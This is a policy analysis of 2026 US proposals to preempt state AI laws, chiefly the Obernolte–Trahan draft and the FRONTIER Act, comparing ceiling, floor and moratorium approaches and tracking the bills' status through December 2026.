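On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. It proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the proposal, states also could not penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model, but they could still enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual images of children.

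National Law Review pointed out that the framework did not explain whether a law like Colorado's original AI statute regulates AI development or protects consumers. A law on AI hiring tools can do both, because an employer may be unable to fix a biased tool without the developer's help.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June. For three years it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside assessment.

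According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), Trahan argued that the plan reshaped state power without removing it. Washington would govern how companies build models, and states would govern how people use them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubted that this division would hold. The draft's definition of "development" included training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe to release. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the slaughterhouse case. Courts would then probably strike down a law that a company could obey only by retraining its model, even if the law was written to regulate use.

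On that reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's AI law, California's AB 2013 on training data and Colorado's replacement statute, as well as the frontier safety laws. It might also have preempted some chatbot laws that protect children. He was more worried that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous.

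Yet he considered the draft's federal rules the best that anyone in Congress had proposed. California can do little about a developer that publishes a vague safety framework (he gave xAI's as an example), but the Commerce Department could set minimum standards by regulation. He also feared that auditors paid by the companies they examine would compete to be lenient, which federal licensing could prevent. He wanted Congress to preempt only the state laws that the new federal rules would replace.

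### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that position in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars a state from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

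- disclosures about catastrophic risk, such as safety frameworks and test results;
- outside audits and verification related to catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

Section 9(c) preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for the companies and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI. It would therefore leave in place Illinois's HB 3773 on hiring, the chatbot laws, and the eight states' consumer-protection suits against OpenAI. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the training-data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

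The word "new" could create a dispute over which state laws the clause blocks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, but all three already exist. If "new" means obligations created after the bill becomes law, all three would remain in force. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, the state laws would be blocked wherever they require more, and a state could argue that duties matching the federal ones are not "new". The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports the sponsors' reading that existing laws are covered, and a judge might give some weight to their summary. Deleting or defining the word would be safer.

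The bill would also leave some gaps between what states lose and what the federal government takes over. Its duty to publish a safety framework covers a frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. SB 53 uses revenue above $500 million in one year. Consider two developers of frontier models:

| Developer | SB 53's framework duty | FRONTIER Act's framework duty |
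|---|---|---|
| $600 million in annual revenue, $900 million in AI spending over three years | Yes | No |
| $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years | No | Yes |

The federal test is more likely to cover a well-funded laboratory that has few customers. But if section 9(b) displaced SB 53, neither government could make the first developer publish a framework. The part on incidents is also broad, because it refers to incidents involving "an AI model", while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring reports about a smaller model used in hospitals, though a judge might read it more narrowly because the heading mentions only "frontier AI".

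In exchange, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

The bill would also restrict the president. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. It would make that procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for this purpose, as it arguably did against Anthropic in June.

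### One state law under a ceiling, a floor and a moratorium

Section 9(b) is a ceiling if the sponsors' reading is right, because states could not go beyond the federal rules in those three areas. A floor sets a federal minimum and lets states require more. A moratorium suspends state laws for a fixed time and, as the Center for American Progress (2025) notes, need not replace them with a federal standard.

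Suppose a state requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within three days. Under both the ceiling and the floor, Congress also requires a framework but allows 15 days for the reports. Under the moratorium, Congress suspends state AI laws for three years and sets no rules of its own.

| Federal approach | Can the state enforce its three-day deadline? | What must the developer do? |
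|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No | Publish a framework and report within 15 days |
| Floor | Yes | Publish a framework and report within three days |
| Moratorium | Not for three years | Nothing under either government's AI rules until the three years end |

If the state's deadline were 30 days, a federal floor would replace it with the federal deadline of 15 days. A federal ceiling might displace even a state framework duty identical to the federal one, because the preemption clause could cover the whole subject.

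When the moratorium ended, the state's law would apply again without a new vote. Congress would need to specify whether the state could then punish a company for what it did during the three years, because a clause that only stops states from enforcing their laws leaves that unclear, much as a temporary injunction does.

A federal floor would give developers little relief. They would have federal duties on top of the state ones, and a company that wanted a single procedure would still have to meet the strictest state's deadline. Supporters of a floor would answer that Congress moves slowly, so states need to be able to respond when a new danger appears.

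### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"?

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Under the "floor preemption" described in the summary, state laws more protective than the bill would stand and weaker ones would be preempted, Broadband Breakfast reported. That would reverse the July bill's approach. SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois could survive wherever they required more than the federal rules.

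Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast still listed the question of who would judge a state law "more protective" as something to watch. Existing statutes offer at least three answers:

- **Courts.** Federal health-privacy rules leave a state law in force if it is "more stringent". The regulations define that phrase with specific criteria, such as whether the state gives patients more access to their records, and judges apply them when a dispute arises.
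- **A federal agency.** Under a 2010 statute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can determine whether a state's consumer-finance law is inconsistent with federal law. A state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers more.
- **The state, subject to federal review.** The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can seek a waiver if it determines that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency then decides whether to grant it.

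The Center for American Progress recommends the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a baseline that states can exceed. That is true for factories and power stations, but California's car rules depend on federal waivers, which can be revoked. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress passed resolutions in 2025 to cancel several others. If the Commerce Department had the final say over state AI laws, the official whom the December order told to list "onerous" ones would also decide which protected people enough to remain in force.

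Courts would be slower but harder for one administration to control. They would still need a definition of "stricter", because a state law can be stricter in one way and weaker in another. Suppose a state requires incident reports within one day but lets a company choose any auditor, while federal law allows 15 days and requires a licensed auditor. A judge who compared the laws as a whole would have to decide whether faster reporting matters more than auditor independence. Comparing them provision by provision would be easier, since the state's deadline could stand while the federal auditing rule applied.

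Some provisions would be hard to classify even then. A state ban on releasing a model that can find serious software flaws, for example, would protect people from attackers but also keep the model from companies that want to repair their own systems. Congress could avoid many such disputes by defining a provision as more protective if it sets a shorter deadline, covers more developers, requires more disclosure or imposes a larger penalty. It could leave bans on release to a separate rule.

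A floor would not necessarily protect state laws from commerce clause suits. Congress can lift the dormant commerce clause's limits, but courts require it to do so in unmistakably clear terms, and a clause that merely leaves state laws alone is usually not enough. To rule out those challenges, Trahan's bill would need to state that it authorises the stricter laws.

### Who supports preemption, and on what terms?

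Developers would gain the most from a ceiling, but industry did not unite behind the June draft. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A single set of rules is worth less to a company if those rules are stricter than the ones it already follows. The FRONTIER Act's supporters stress that it covers only a few large developers. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said smaller firms could spend their time building technology without "unnecessary federal red tape".

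State attorneys general from both parties have opposed broad preemption, and forty of them signed a letter against the moratorium in May 2025. The FRONTIER Act gives them less reason to object, because it would preserve their general consumer-protection powers and let them enforce the federal rules. State legislators would lose more. In June, a group of them from around the country warned Trahan that a federal framework could gut existing consumer protections, Axios reported.

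Safety and consumer groups disagree about how much to concede. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption to catastrophic risk, according to Capitol Releases, which carries statements from members of Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill's preemption has no end date. The new version is worse in that respect, because the June draft would have displaced more state laws but only for three years, while the July bill's narrower bar would last until Congress repealed it. The group also disliked letting developers weigh a model's benefits against its dangers when deciding whether to release it.

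Both parties are divided over AI regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation. Bullock quotes a House Democratic commission on AI complaining that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House and many congressional Republicans want one national standard, but some Republicans helped defeat the 2025 moratorium because it would have overridden their own states' laws. Those divisions leave room for a narrow bill, and the FRONTIER Act had three original sponsors from each party.

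### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. In September Trahan helped lead a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), but no vote seems to have followed.

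This year's defence bill does not appear to include AI preemption either. Supporters could still try to add it late, as they did in 2025, so the final text will need checking.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, which makes a broad ceiling or a bare moratorium much less likely to pass there. Trahan's floor has better prospects there, but it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature. He has asked for a law that forbids conflicting state rules, and a floor would leave the strictest of them in force. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers. Obernolte does not appear to have endorsed the change, and without Republican support the floor is unlikely to become law while Trump is president.
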